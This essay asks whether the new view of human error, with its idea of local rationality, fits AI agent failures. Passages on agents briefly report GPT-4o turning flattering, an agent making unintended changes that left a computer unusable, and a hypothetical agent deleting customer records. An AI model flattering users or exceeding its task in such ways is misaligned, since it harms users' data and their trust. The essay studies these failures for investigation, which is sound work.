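# Is "human error" the wrong model for AI agent failures? Local rationality and the new view of error

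## What are the old and new views of human error, and what is an AI agent made of?

Explaining an accident as "human error" means attributing it to something a person did wrong or failed to do, such as a pilot pulling the wrong lever or a nurse giving the wrong dose. Accident investigations often end there. Since the 1940s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, have objected that this explanation identifies the last act before the accident but omits what made that act likely. The same dispute now surrounds AI agents, which are language models that are connected to tools and can take a series of actions towards a goal. When an agent deletes data or goes beyond its instructions, somebody has to decide whether the agent judged badly or whether people made the failure likely through the access, tools or instructions they gave it.

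### Wheels and flaps

The objection began in aviation during the Second World War, when American accident reports cited "pilot error" more and more often, according to Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, a history of the field by one of its early members. In 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, looked into why crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the hinged surfaces on the wings that help an aircraft fly slowly. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made this mistake. The remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap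 control. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped making the error.

Roscoe wrote half a century later, largely from memory and correspondence, and gives no counts. Retellings have since simplified the story. The Cognitive Science Society's *Building better cockpits* tells it only about the B-17, which may be the wrong aircraft to choose. In the aviation-history forum thread *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a contributor who had consulted the factory drawings reported that the B-17's wheel switch had a spring-loaded guard from the E model onwards, well before 1943. A hobbyist's reading of old drawings is also thin evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the B-17 example.

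The work of Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same base, provides firmer evidence. In 1947 they studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which they gathered through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Their companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments and describes the method. They asked pilots to describe in detail one error they had made or watched someone else make. They accepted only first-hand and eyewitness accounts, kept them anonymous, and sorted them by type. The most common single error, 13 percent of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. No single class of pilot or level of experience accounted for the errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design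 should be able to eliminate most of them.

Stories that pilots volunteer cannot show how often an error happens per flight, or how many errors a more careful pilot would have avoided. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, classed the method as a way of finding problems, separate from controlled experiments. The argument rests on the fact that the errors clustered around particular instruments and controls, and that veterans made them as well as beginners. The safety researchers Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, add that pilots often caught these errors in time, and that accidents usually required some further circumstance.

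An undated newspaper item, headlined *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives figures for what is probably the study of the 460 errors. Half of the errors involved operating the wrong control. The famous example, confusing the flaps with the wheels, made up one in eight of all the errors. In the item, Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, asked for standard cockpits and more training for pilots.

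### Two views of error

Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher who worked at Linköping and Lund universities in Sweden, treats Fitts and Jones as the founders of a way of thinking about accidents that he calls the new view of human error. He contrasts it with an old view. The table draws on Dekker's article *Punishing People or Learning from Failure* and his handbook *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*.

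| | Old view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| What human error is | A cause of accidents | A symptom of trouble deeper inside the system |
| How safe the system is | Basically safe; unreliable people are the chief threat | Not safe in itself; people create safety while pursuing goals that conflict |
| What an investigator looks for | Wrong decisions and bad judgments | The reasons those decisions made sense at the time |
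| What improves safety | Selection, procedures, automation, training, discipline | Changing the tools, tasks and conditions that produce the errors |

Several other people developed this position. David Woods, an engineer of human-machine systems at Ohio State University, and Richard Cook, an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago, applied it to medicine. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, worked with Woods on treating operator and machine as one system. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, studied how operators of nuclear and other industrial plants cope with faults. Woods and Cook take from him the idea that trouble comes when the demands of the work exceed the resources for doing it. The position rests on a principle they call local rationality, which is that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time.

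A case in the *Field Guide* shows how the two views treat the same facts. A VIP jet with a fault in its pitch control, which raises and lowers the nose, began to oscillate violently during descent, and seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts died. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had dismissed a warning light as a false alarm and had not switched on the seatbelt sign at the start of the descent, as the procedures required. On the old view, that comes close to a full explanation. Dekker asks why the pilots dismissed the light. The aircraft had been flying with the fault for a long time, there was no checklist for the warning light, and no manual explained that slowing to below 260 knots would avoid the oscillations. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it, makes the light look like a clearer warning than it was. Dekker's explanation of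 the seatbelt sign is weaker. He suggests that pilots tire of signalling to important passengers who will not sit down, and who may also be their employers. This is plausible, but the *Field Guide* does not establish that these pilots thought so.

The new view accepts that people make errors ("People screw up the whole time", the *Field Guide* concedes), but it rejects stopping the inquiry there. It rests partly on a practical claim. Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) argue that looking behind the error is more productive because it steers organisations away from quick fixes and towards changes from which they can learn. This claim is independent of whether the error caused the accident.

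The two views may be less opposed than the table suggests. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*, calls them "almost totally irreconcilable". But Roscoe, a career cockpit designer, thought that design could make the largest and most abrupt differences, and that selection and training also helped and were easier for managers to change. Garrett's two requests also suggest that the views are compatible to some extent.

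### The sharp end, the blunt end and four kinds of error

Suppose a nurse gives a baby ten times the intended dose of a drug, and the baby dies. The nurse works at what safety researchers call the sharp end, where people act directly on the process, here the patient. Woods and Cook describe the blunt end as controlling the resources and constraints that people at the sharp end face, including incentives that sometimes conflict. In this case, the blunt end includes the manufacturer that designed the label, the managers who set shifts and patient loads, and the regulators above them. An investigator who follows the *Field Guide* would collect evidence on all of these, and on fatigue, distraction and the arrangements for double-checking doses, before explaining what the nurse did.

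Safety researchers also sort unsafe acts at the sharp end into four types, based mostly on the work of the British psychologist James Reason. A slip is an action carried out wrongly, as when a pilot means to raise the flaps but moves the landing gear lever. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step in a checklist. A mistake is an action that goes as planned when the plan was wrong for the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, often habitual and often with no wish to do harm.

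Dekker distrusts schemes that classify errors, including the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of aviation accidents under labels such as "poor decisions". He considers such labels judgments presented as explanations. An investigator who files a crash under "poor decisions" still does not know why the pilot made those decisions.

### The parts of an agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw partly on that same aviation scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which proposes a framework for investigating agent failures and divides their causes into three groups. System factors are choices in development and design, such as the training data. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request or a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's own observing, understanding, deciding or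 acting. These are the causes closest to the harm, and Ezell and colleagues hold that they arise from the other two groups, which puts their framework near the new view. Dekker's warning still applies, because "the agent misunderstood the request" may be true without explaining why the agent misunderstood it.

An AI agent has several parts, and different organizations may control them. The developer here is the company that trains the model. The tool vendor sells the product built on the model, such as a coding assistant, and the infrastructure provider hosts the servers and databases the agent acts on. The table shows a common arrangement, but one company may fill several of these roles. For example, a business that builds its own agent on its own servers controls nearly everything except the model.

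| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that reads text and chooses the next step | Developer |
| Instructions | A standing text called the system prompt, plus the task at hand | Developer or tool vendor for the system prompt, user for the task |
| Scaffolding | Code that builds the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results | Tool vendor |
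| Tools | A browser, a command line, an email account, a database connection | Tool vendor and outside suppliers; the user chooses which to connect |
| Permissions | What the agent's credentials and tools technically allow it to do | Infrastructure provider defines the options, user picks among them |
| Monitoring | Logs, alerts and requests for approval | Tool vendor and infrastructure provider |
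| Recovery | Backups, undo functions, delays before a deletion takes effect | Infrastructure provider and user |

The setup is everything in the table after the first row. Faults in different rows can look alike to someone who sees only the output, even though they need different fixes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, so the fault lay in the instructions. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o had become excessively flattering after an update. OpenAI suspected several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial on their own. Faults in the scaffolding can also be hard to identify from the output. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the code around it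 does not show it all the error messages.

An agent works at the sharp end, as the pilot and the nurse did, and the parties in the table's last column are its blunt end. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can change the model itself, whereas Chapanis could redesign a lever but do little to change the pilots. Every copy of a model also has the same training, so a fault in the model can recur wherever it is used. Ezell and colleagues accordingly count training among the system factors, and note that such factors can be responsible for entire classes of incidents. A fault in the agent may therefore be part of the "deeper trouble", and a search for the causes of an error can lead back to the model.

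In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris reported that an agent with remote access to a computer had made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. If the cause was the model's poor judgment about when to stop, the developer should retrain it. Retraining affects every place where people use the new version, but it leaves the agent's broad access in place for the next model, or for an attacker who takes control of the agent. If the access was broader than the task required, whoever issued the credential should narrow it. That protects this one computer, but the model will behave as before wherever else it has broad access. Blaming the user for granting the access is the easiest response and is sometimes fair, for instance when the user ignored a clear warning, but it changes neither the model nor the credential.

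## Why is "human error" called a judgment and not a cause?

Retraining the model, narrowing the credential and blaming the user are three responses to the same unusable computer, and each begins with a decision about what to call the fault. Such a decision is an attribution, a judgment made after the event that assigns an outcome to a person, a machine or a condition. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe attributing error as "fundamentally a social and psychological process and not an objective, technical one". Supporters of the new view often go a step further and conclude that human error is a judgment and therefore not a cause. Several authors contributed to the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

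1. People use "human error" for the cause of an accident, for an event during it and for its outcome, so the phrase has no settled meaning.
2. Calling an act an error requires a standard, and people usually choose the standard once they know the outcome.
3. The search for causes has no natural end. It stops when somebody reaches a cause that is familiar or that they know how to fix.
4. When the same behaviour turns out well, nobody calls it an error.

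The premises are mostly sound, and they support the claim that "human error" is a judgment. But the act labeled an error could still have contributed to the accident.

### Three uses of one phrase

Hollnagel and René Amalberti distinguished the three uses in 2001. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research on error, draws on their analysis to explain how the phrase misleads. Someone who says that a crash "was due to human error" offers the error as a cause, and the inquiry tends to end there. Someone who says that selecting a certain autopilot mode was an error is describing an event, and must have some idea of what the right selection would have been. In the third use, the error is the harm itself. Read and colleagues find this use in *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 American report on patient safety. The report called for changes to the whole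 system of care, but it did not separate medical harm from medical error, and so drew attention to the performance of individual staff.

The uses are easy to confuse in statistics. The American road safety agency assigns 94 percent of crashes to the driver, and people repeat this as the claim that human error causes 94 percent of serious accidents. The agency's figure is a classification of crashes, but the popular version seems to imply that better drivers, or no drivers, would prevent nearly all of them. Read and colleagues note that people use such figures to justify replacing humans with automation.

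Even when "error" refers to an event, it applies only if there is a standard, the act falls short of it, and the person could have acted otherwise. A pilot whose control cable snaps has not made an error. The standard may also be set by someone else. Green, in *Understanding Human "Error"*, quotes a 1983 definition of error as an action outside limits that the system sets, and imagines a motorway with lanes seven feet wide for cars that are six feet wide. A driver who drifts one foot from the centre has entered the next lane. The same drift would go unnoticed in an ordinary lane, so the engineer who set the lane width helped decide what counts as bad driving.

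An ambiguous word can still be useful if the speaker makes the intended meaning clear. The first premise therefore gives investigators reason to use "error" carefully, but little reason to drop it.

### Standards that investigators find afterwards

In 1995 an airliner flew into a mountainside near Cali, Colombia. The official investigators faulted one of the pilots for making a computer entry without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval, as procedures required. Boeing, the manufacturer, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left, including the map display and the heading indicators. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, uses both findings to show how investigators choose the standard they judge a crew by. They know where the flight ended, so they know which rule and which instrument would have mattered, and they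 measure the crew against those. If no rule or instrument fits, they can still appeal to "good airmanship", which is vague enough to apply anyway.

Dekker argues that behaviour departs from written guidance almost everywhere, including on flights that end safely, so finding such a mismatch after a crash does little to explain the crash. He also argues that an instrument can display a fact that a crew busy with several other tasks is unable to notice.

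The objection is partly right, but the rule about the second pilot's approval already existed when the aircraft took off, even though the investigators picked it out afterwards. Dekker also goes too far when he treats the crew's "hurry" as an artifact of the investigators' method. They inferred it from remarks made over more than half an hour of flight, but on the cockpit recording, the first officer accepts a change of runway with the words "we'll have to scramble to get down". For that decision at least, the evidence of haste comes from before the crash.

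Having a standard to judge people by also affects who gets blamed. Read and colleagues point out that frontline workers operate under detailed procedures, which others can use to judge them. Managers and designers have more latitude, so their decisions look like reasonable trade-offs between cost, time and safety. Pilots and nurses also make trade-offs, but theirs look like violations because they depart from written rules. More time also passes between a manager's decision and an accident, so other people's decisions can intervene. An investigator who looks for departures from a written standard will therefore find most of them among frontline workers, however much managers and designers contributed to the accident.

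### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

Experiments support the claim that knowing an outcome distorts judgments of this kind. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. In the basic design, as Woods and Cook describe it, participants read about a historical or social event and estimated the probability of several possible outcomes. Some were also told how the event had ended, and different groups were given different endings so that the result could not depend on one ending having been likelier from the start. The experimenters asked these participants to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still rated it as more probable than the uninformed participants did. The bias persisted even when experimenters warned people about it beforehand. People also overestimated what others had known in advance and misremembered what they had known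 themselves.

Hindsight bias affects judgments of how probable a result seemed, while outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988, affects judgments of how good a decision was. In a typical study of outcome bias, two groups read the same description of a decision, and the experimenters randomly assign one group a bad outcome and the other a neutral one. The group that reads about the bad outcome judges the decision more severely. Woods and Cook (1999) report in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* that warning people about this effect does not remove it either.

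Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) ran the study closest to a real investigation. They asked anaesthetists to judge the care in cases that differed only in their outcomes. The anaesthetists consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as up to standard when it was neutral. Woods and colleagues caution elsewhere that biases found in college students doing artificial tasks may explain little about disasters. This caution applies less here because the judges were professionals assessing work like their own.

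Woods and Cook report the direction of these effects but not their size, so their account does not show how many real verdicts would change if reviewers did not know the outcome. It also does not show which group of anaesthetists was right. The care was identical, so the two sets of ratings cannot both be correct, but the lenient group could be the one that was mistaken. Outcome bias would then protect careless people who were lucky, as well as condemning careful people after a bad outcome. Outside the laboratory, a bad outcome can also be legitimate evidence. Real records are incomplete, so a patient's death may be a reason to suspect something that the record leaves out. The experimenters excluded this possibility by writing the cases themselves and assigning the endings at random.

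The fourth premise, that nobody calls the same behaviour an error when it succeeds, fits these results well. Suppose an AI agent deletes every folder that looks unused. On Monday the folders contain temporary files, and on Tuesday, customer records. The agent may have reasoned the same way both times, but only Tuesday's deletion will appear in an incident report. Someone who reads only incident reports therefore cannot tell how often the same behaviour does no harm.

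Slips are an exception. A pilot who reaches for the flaps, moves the wheel lever by mistake and puts it back a second later will call that an error, although nothing came of it. Many of the errors that pilots described to Fitts and Jones were of this type. HindSight (2023), an air-safety magazine, offers a way to reconcile such cases with the premise. It says the outcome always matters to whether people judge something erroneous, but "may take many forms". For the pilot, the movement of the wrong lever is enough to count as the outcome. The premise is most convincing for decisions, where the person did what they meant to do and only later events made it look wrong.

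### Where the search for causes stops

Any cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen calls the criterion for stopping a "stop rule", under which the search ends at a cause that is familiar or that somebody knows how to fix. Woods and Cook say the search usually stops at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later found wide differences between observers in general. The method required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope, and people did this differently. Maskelyne had stopped at the cause he could remove, and dismissing Kinnebrook left the method as imprecise as before.

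Dekker's modern example is the crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire. Mechanics working for a contractor had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. Dekker looked further back and found that there were no caps in Miami for the mechanics to fit. The work card also expected the mechanics, many of them Spanish speakers, to distinguish generators that were "expired" (past their approved life) from generators that were not "expended" (still able to fire). He compares the causes of an accident to cracks spreading through a window, and concludes that investigators choose when to stop looking because the evidence does not determine where to stop.

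Stopping early has several attractions. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a chapter by Hollnagel, borrows an explanation from Nietzsche, who thought that the unknown makes people uneasy and that they accept the first familiar explanation because it brings relief. Read and colleagues mention duller reasons. A simple cause is cheaper to find, managers and courts prefer it, and an organisation that blames one employee can carry on as before. (Companies that sell AI agents have similar reasons to care about the choice of label.)

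The last cause in the chain is still real, since the mechanics did load the generators without caps. The stop rule also applies to the causes that supporters of the new view prefer. A human-factors researcher who traces the accident to a confusing work card has stopped at something familiar that human-factors researchers know how to fix. Woods and colleagues acknowledge this in the parable that opens their book. Visitors blame an explosion on managers and designers instead of the operator. Someone in the crowd points out that the visitors also have the benefit of hindsight, and they have no answer.

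### The dispute over classifying errors

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to make investigators look beyond the pilot. Investigators who use it look for failures at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Shappell and Wiegmann reject the old view in principle, and have called it "overly simplistic, if not naive" to write off accidents as pilot error.

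Dekker thinks Shappell and Wiegmann return to the old view in practice. They remark that after a fatal crash, a pilot's friends and supervisors often say they "knew it would happen to him some day". Under HFACS, supervisors who saw this coming and did nothing share the blame. Dekker sees this as the same hindsight applied to someone more senior. "Failure to provide oversight" explains no more about a supervisor than "poor decisions" does about a pilot. He also complains that the scheme mentions poor design only at the fourth level, as one undifferentiated item. An investigator could list the wartime wheel and flap levers there without recording what was wrong with them.

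Dekker's second complaint is about counting errors. *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* begins with an American estimate that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. The country has about 700,000 physicians, so the upper figure means one death a year for every seven doctors. Eighty million gun owners cause about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or one for every 53,000 owners. By this measure, doctors are about 7,500 times as dangerous. Dekker means this as a joke, but it is a better argument against careless counting than against counting itself. The ratio falls to about 3,400 with the lower estimate of deaths. More importantly, doctors treat sick people all day, while a gun may go unused all year. A rate per patient treated would remove much of the absurdity.

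A field study that Hollnagel and Amalberti reported in 2001 raises a further problem for counting errors. After the same training, psychologists and air traffic controllers used the same method to record errors while watching other controllers at work. The two groups recorded different numbers and kinds of error, and very few errors appeared in both sets of notes. The psychologists tended to describe errors as lapses of attention or memory, while the observing controllers referred to equipment, staffing and time. The controllers who had been watched then explained that both groups were wrong about some of the "errors", which were deliberate ways of handling problems the observers had not noticed.

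Dekker acknowledges that people want error counts because they give a quick estimate of risk, allow comparisons between hospitals or airlines, and can prompt a deeper inquiry. Read and colleagues add that error categories have helped people learn from accidents and near misses, and design better interfaces and systems that tolerate errors. They cite studies of railway accidents in Australia and collisions at sea. Some methods are used before an accident happens. In one, called SHERPA, an analyst breaks a task into steps, goes through a list of ways each step could go wrong, rates how likely and how serious each would be, and proposes remedies.

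The history of the new view also supports classification. Fitts and Jones classified errors themselves, although Dekker accuses classifiers of abandoning their legacy. Woods and Cook write that researchers are bad at predicting when errors will happen but often good at predicting which kinds, which assumes that errors can be sorted into kinds. Hollnagel himself devised CREAM, a method for classifying and predicting errors. It had 1,149 citations by the end of 2020, the most of any error method that Read and colleagues reviewed, compared with 252 for HFACS. Citations do not measure how often investigators use a method or whether it works, but they suggest that people can be sceptical about error and still be interested in classifying errors.

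Dekker's claim that counting errors is "ultimately meaningless" does not fit Fitts and Jones's work. Error categories helped them decide where to look, and they found the explanation by examining the cockpit.

Read and colleagues divide their field into three camps. Some researchers still use the term "error" because they think people must name errors to learn from them. Others use it with outsiders for convenience but reject the simple idea behind it. A third group has abandoned it as unclear and harmful, and Read and colleagues expect this group to grow. Read and colleagues themselves advise rejecting human error as a cause of accidents and using neutral words such as "decision", "action" and "event", but they would keep the methods for predicting errors when designing equipment.

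### From "a judgment" to "not a cause"

People need a standard to call an act an error, but this does not show that the act had no effect. The nurse who gives a baby ten times the intended dose has made an error by the standard of the prescription, but the dose would be just as lethal if hospitals stopped using the word "error". In the same way, a command to delete a database removes the data whether a reviewer later calls it bad judgment, a misunderstanding or obedience to a careless instruction.

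Woods and Cook hold that accidents in complex systems require several factors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". If so, removing any one factor would have prevented the accident. If the operator's act was one of those factors, it was as necessary as the confusing display or the missing checklist. This is a strong argument against calling the act *the* cause, but it implies that the act was *a* cause.

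An act can also be an error and make no difference to the outcome. The pilots of the VIP jet broke the airline's rules by leaving the seatbelt sign off, but this changed nothing if their passengers would have ignored the sign, as Dekker's account suggests they might have. To find out whether an act mattered, an investigator has to ask what would have happened without it. Dekker allows that such questions may help people find countermeasures, but denies that they explain why the person acted. He is right about that, but why the aircraft crashed is a separate question. The pilot's act can be a large part of why it crashed, even though calling the act an "error" does nothing to explain why the pilot did it.

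Supporters of the new view make two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that human error does not exist. Hollnagel questioned its existence as early as 1983, and Dekker titled one paper *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*. The weak claim is that errors may exist but the label explains nothing. A review of the controversy, *The 'new view' of human error*, traces the new view to the school of Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods, and notes that this school approached error differently from Reason. In 2003, Reason and Alan Hobbs wrote that some psychologists deny that errors exist, and declined to pursue "that doubtful line of argument".

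Dekker defends the strong thesis by arguing that observers construct errors. Specialists agree on a vocabulary and train each other to apply it, and an error then looks like a fact to anyone with the training. His main evidence is the disagreement between psychologists and controllers. But observers can disagree because their method is poor, and it counts against him that the controllers who did the work could correct both groups because they knew what they had been trying to do. His example of a pilot who enters the wrong altitude in the flight computer has a similar weakness, because observers may not know whether to file it under "procedure" or "proficiency", but they do not dispute that the altitude was wrong.

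Slips are the clearest difficulty for the strong thesis. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter by Reason, describes error as a deviation of some kind, and a person can deviate from their own current intention. The copilot who meant to raise the flaps but raised the wheels had a standard in mind before anything went wrong, so no investigator supplied it. Read and colleagues have doubts about the term but accept that it can usefully describe behaviour that departs from what the person intended or expected. The strong thesis also undermines claims its supporters want to keep. If errors are unreal because specialists construct them, then so are the "error-producing conditions" that new-view investigators find in tools and organisations. Dekker seems prepared to accept some of this, since he calls all models of safety "negotiable and refutable", but it would leave the new view with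 no better claim to the facts than the old one.

A narrower version of the claim, that error is not a separate kind of mental process, is easier to defend. Woods and colleagues hold that the same factors govern expert performance and error, so the quick recognition that usually helps an anaesthetist will occasionally lead to a mistake. The fourth premise supports this version, at least for decisions. It means that investigators should not expect to find a special mechanism that switches on before accidents, but giving the wrong dose or pulling the wrong lever is still a real error.

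The premises support the weak thesis much better, though "nothing" is slightly too strong. If an act was a slip, the plan was sound but the execution failed, so an investigator has reason to examine the controls before the training. Saying only that a person "made an error" rules out little more than sabotage or a mechanical failure such as a snapped cable. Kinnebrook's readings did differ from Maskelyne's, but calling him a bad observer did not explain why.

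The weak thesis applies equally to labels for the blunt end. "The permissions were misconfigured" may identify a condition that was necessary for an agent to delete the data, but it does not explain why somebody granted those permissions. Whether the label is applied to a person or an agent, the investigator still has to find out what information that person or agent had at the time, which is the subject of local rationality.

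## What does it mean to say that an action made sense locally?

An investigator who relies on local rationality assumes that what a nurse knew, attended to and wanted will usually explain why she gave the wrong dose, however strange the act looks afterwards. Readers can easily mistake this assumption for a claim that the act was right. It is also hard to say what evidence could disprove it.

### Where the principle comes from

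The philosopher Karl Popper wanted historians and social scientists to explain actions through what he called situational logic. This means reconstructing a person's aims, beliefs and circumstances until the action looks like a fitting response to them, without needing to guess at the person's character. *Local Rationality*, an undated guide for people who review accidents, traces the principle of local rationality to Popper's 1963 work. Woods and colleagues took it from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of cognitive science.

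Simon argued in 1957 that the capacity of the human mind is very small compared with the problems people have to solve. People therefore "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough instead of continuing to look for the best one. Newell's 1982 principle of rationality is that an agent uses its knowledge to pursue its goals. Woods and colleagues combine these ideas, arguing that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals but notice only some of the evidence, recall only some of what they know, and often have conflicting goals. The rationality is "local" because the investigator judges it from the person's point of view at the time. Woods and Cook say that it does not mean agreement with outside standards such as policies or procedures.

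Woods and colleagues argue that any problem-solver with finite time and memory, including a machine, has to leave something out, so they do not treat these limits as a human defect. Leaving things out can improve the result. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, cite experiments by John Payne and colleagues in which simplified methods of choosing gave a higher proportion of correct answers when time was short.

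Cook and Woods sort the influences on what people decide to do into three groups:

- **Knowledge** covers what people know and whether it comes to mind when they need it. In one study, some pilots could recite facts about the cockpit automation in a debriefing but had failed to use them in flight. Cook and Woods call this inert knowledge.
- **Attention** is limited, so people have to keep choosing what to look at. They can switch too often to form a coherent picture, or stay with an early diagnosis after the evidence has turned against it.
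- **Goals** conflict. An anaesthetist who sees a hint of heart disease can order more tests, but the tests cost money, delay the operation and may show nothing.

Dekker says more bluntly in his handbooks for investigators that what people did must have made sense to them at the time, because otherwise they would not have done it.

### A drug pump in the operating theatre

Cook and Woods describe a case in enough detail to follow the physicians' view from moment to moment. For a patient's coronary bypass surgery, the team had set up five computerised devices that control drug flow by detecting falling drops. One controlled sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers blood pressure. The team had assembled this device in a way that would let the drug run freely, whatever the controller did. Nobody noticed, because a closed valve further down the tube was blocking the flow.

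| What the drug was doing | What the physicians could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Not flowing, because the valve was closed | Systolic blood pressure above 160; an alarm soon after they started the device | Checked the tubing, found the closed valve, opened it and restarted the device |
| Pouring through too fast to form separate drops, so the sensor detected none | The same alarm message, which seemed to mean that no drug was flowing; blood pressure falling | Decided that the patient no longer needed the drug and pressed "off" |
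| Still pouring, because the button cut the power and left the tube open | A device that was off; blood pressure below 60 | Looked for other causes; gave fluid, which failed, and then drugs to raise the pressure, which worked |
| Nearly used up | The drug bags, which they looked at while hanging a new one on the same stand | Found the source |

The patient suffered no lasting harm. The physicians had little to prompt them to look at the bag, though it seems obvious afterwards that they should have. An aluminium shield hid the bag as it shrank, the sensor covered the chamber where the drops fall, and the tubes of several devices ran together. The physicians also believed they had ruled the device out, since it was off.

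The physicians had to keep the patient alive and find out what was wrong. These goals conflicted because the patient's blood pressure would stay dangerously low while they traced tubes. They treated the patient first, and happened to choose a drug ideal for counteracting nitroprusside. Woods and colleagues compare them with physicians in a separate study of simulated emergencies, about a third of whom undertreated low blood pressure because they concentrated on finding its cause.

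The reconstruction is persuasive, but it depends partly on what the physicians reported after the event, when they knew the answer. It also leaves open whether they should have kept suspecting the drug, since the patient's blood pressure fell just after they had opened a valve on a drug that lowers it. Cook and Woods explain that the suspicion did not last because the device indicated no flow and then that it was off. They think that if the patient had been in less danger, the physicians might have asked whether "off" could mean something else.

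The physicians were still mistaken in believing that no drug was flowing. Woods and colleagues accept that locally rational behaviour can be erroneous, and they count the team's own assembly of the device among the causes. *Local Rationality* goes too far when it concludes that there is no hidden correct decision, only decisions that made sense locally. In this case, the correct decision was to close the valve.

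### Rules, shortcuts and Safety-II

An action can also make sense locally even though it breaks a rule. One weekend, the anaesthetist in charge at a large hospital had a team of four, including herself, and five emergency operations waiting in two buildings. The general rule was to keep one anaesthetist free in case a trauma patient needed immediate surgery, which happened once or twice a week. She assigned all four to the waiting cases. No trauma patient arrived, and the team finished all the operations.

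Cook and Woods give her reasons. The waiting cases were urgent and surgeons were pressing her to start them. She had received no warning of a trauma patient, it was early in the day, and most trauma came in late in the evening. Clearing the list quickly would leave people free when they were most likely to be needed. Woods and colleagues say that she violated policy. They ask whether anyone would call her decision an error if a trauma patient had arrived, and whether holding an anaesthetist back would have been the error if a waiting patient had deteriorated.

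Hollnagel calls the general pattern the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organisations can rarely be both as quick and as careful as they would like. They check less when the pressure to produce is high, and they check more but get less done when they put safety first. The shortcut that keeps the operating list moving on most days will occasionally let a sick patient through untested. Hollnagel concludes that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, and that investigators who study only failures will misjudge those adjustments.

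For a flight-simulator study, Nadine Sarter and Woods planned a chain of faults that began with an underfilled fuel tank and a broken gauge. They expected crews to follow the standard fuel procedure, lose an engine and then lose hydraulic systems. One flight engineer heard that the gauge was broken and arranged the fuel in a non-standard way, in case of further trouble. None of the later faults occurred. He made an error by the standard of the procedure, but the result suggests foresight. If he had mishandled the unfamiliar arrangement, it could have added to the trouble.

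Hollnagel developed a programme called Safety-II from such cases. He gave the name Safety-I to the usual idea of safety as the absence of accidents and injuries. Safety-II is "the ability to succeed under expected and unexpected conditions alike", a definition that *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) quotes and criticises. Followers of Safety-II study how work normally goes well and try to strengthen what makes it go well.

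The claim about everyday adjustments is plausible, but it is less informative than it sounds. Two shortcuts can both be everyday adjustments even if one fails once in a million uses and the other once in fifty, and somebody has to count failures to tell them apart. Cooper reports a related objection from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that nobody can say whether things went right for safety without first defining what going wrong would be. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) also argues that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

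### Can the principle be wrong?

A clever investigator can make almost any act look sensible by assuming suitable beliefs and goals. If a physician ignores an alarm, the investigator can suppose that she thought it was false or, if there is no sign of that, that she was busy. Dekker's wording encourages this, because if the only evidence that an act made sense is that the person did it, the principle is true by definition and doesn't explain why the person acted that way.

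Popper saw a version of this difficulty and conceded that people do not always act appropriately to their situation, so the principle is false as a universal law. He recommended keeping it anyway. When an explanation fails, the researcher should first suspect the description of the situation and ask what the person believed or wanted that it left out. Woods and colleagues treat local rationality similarly. They call it an assumption, make an exception for sabotage, and tell investigators to build a model of how the behaviour could have been rational.

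This makes the principle mainly a rule of method. It is a good rule because it keeps investigators searching even after they have found somebody to blame. But an investigator who starts by assuming that an act made sense cannot then report that as a finding. The findings are the specific facts, such as the device giving the same alarm for no flow and for unrestricted flow.

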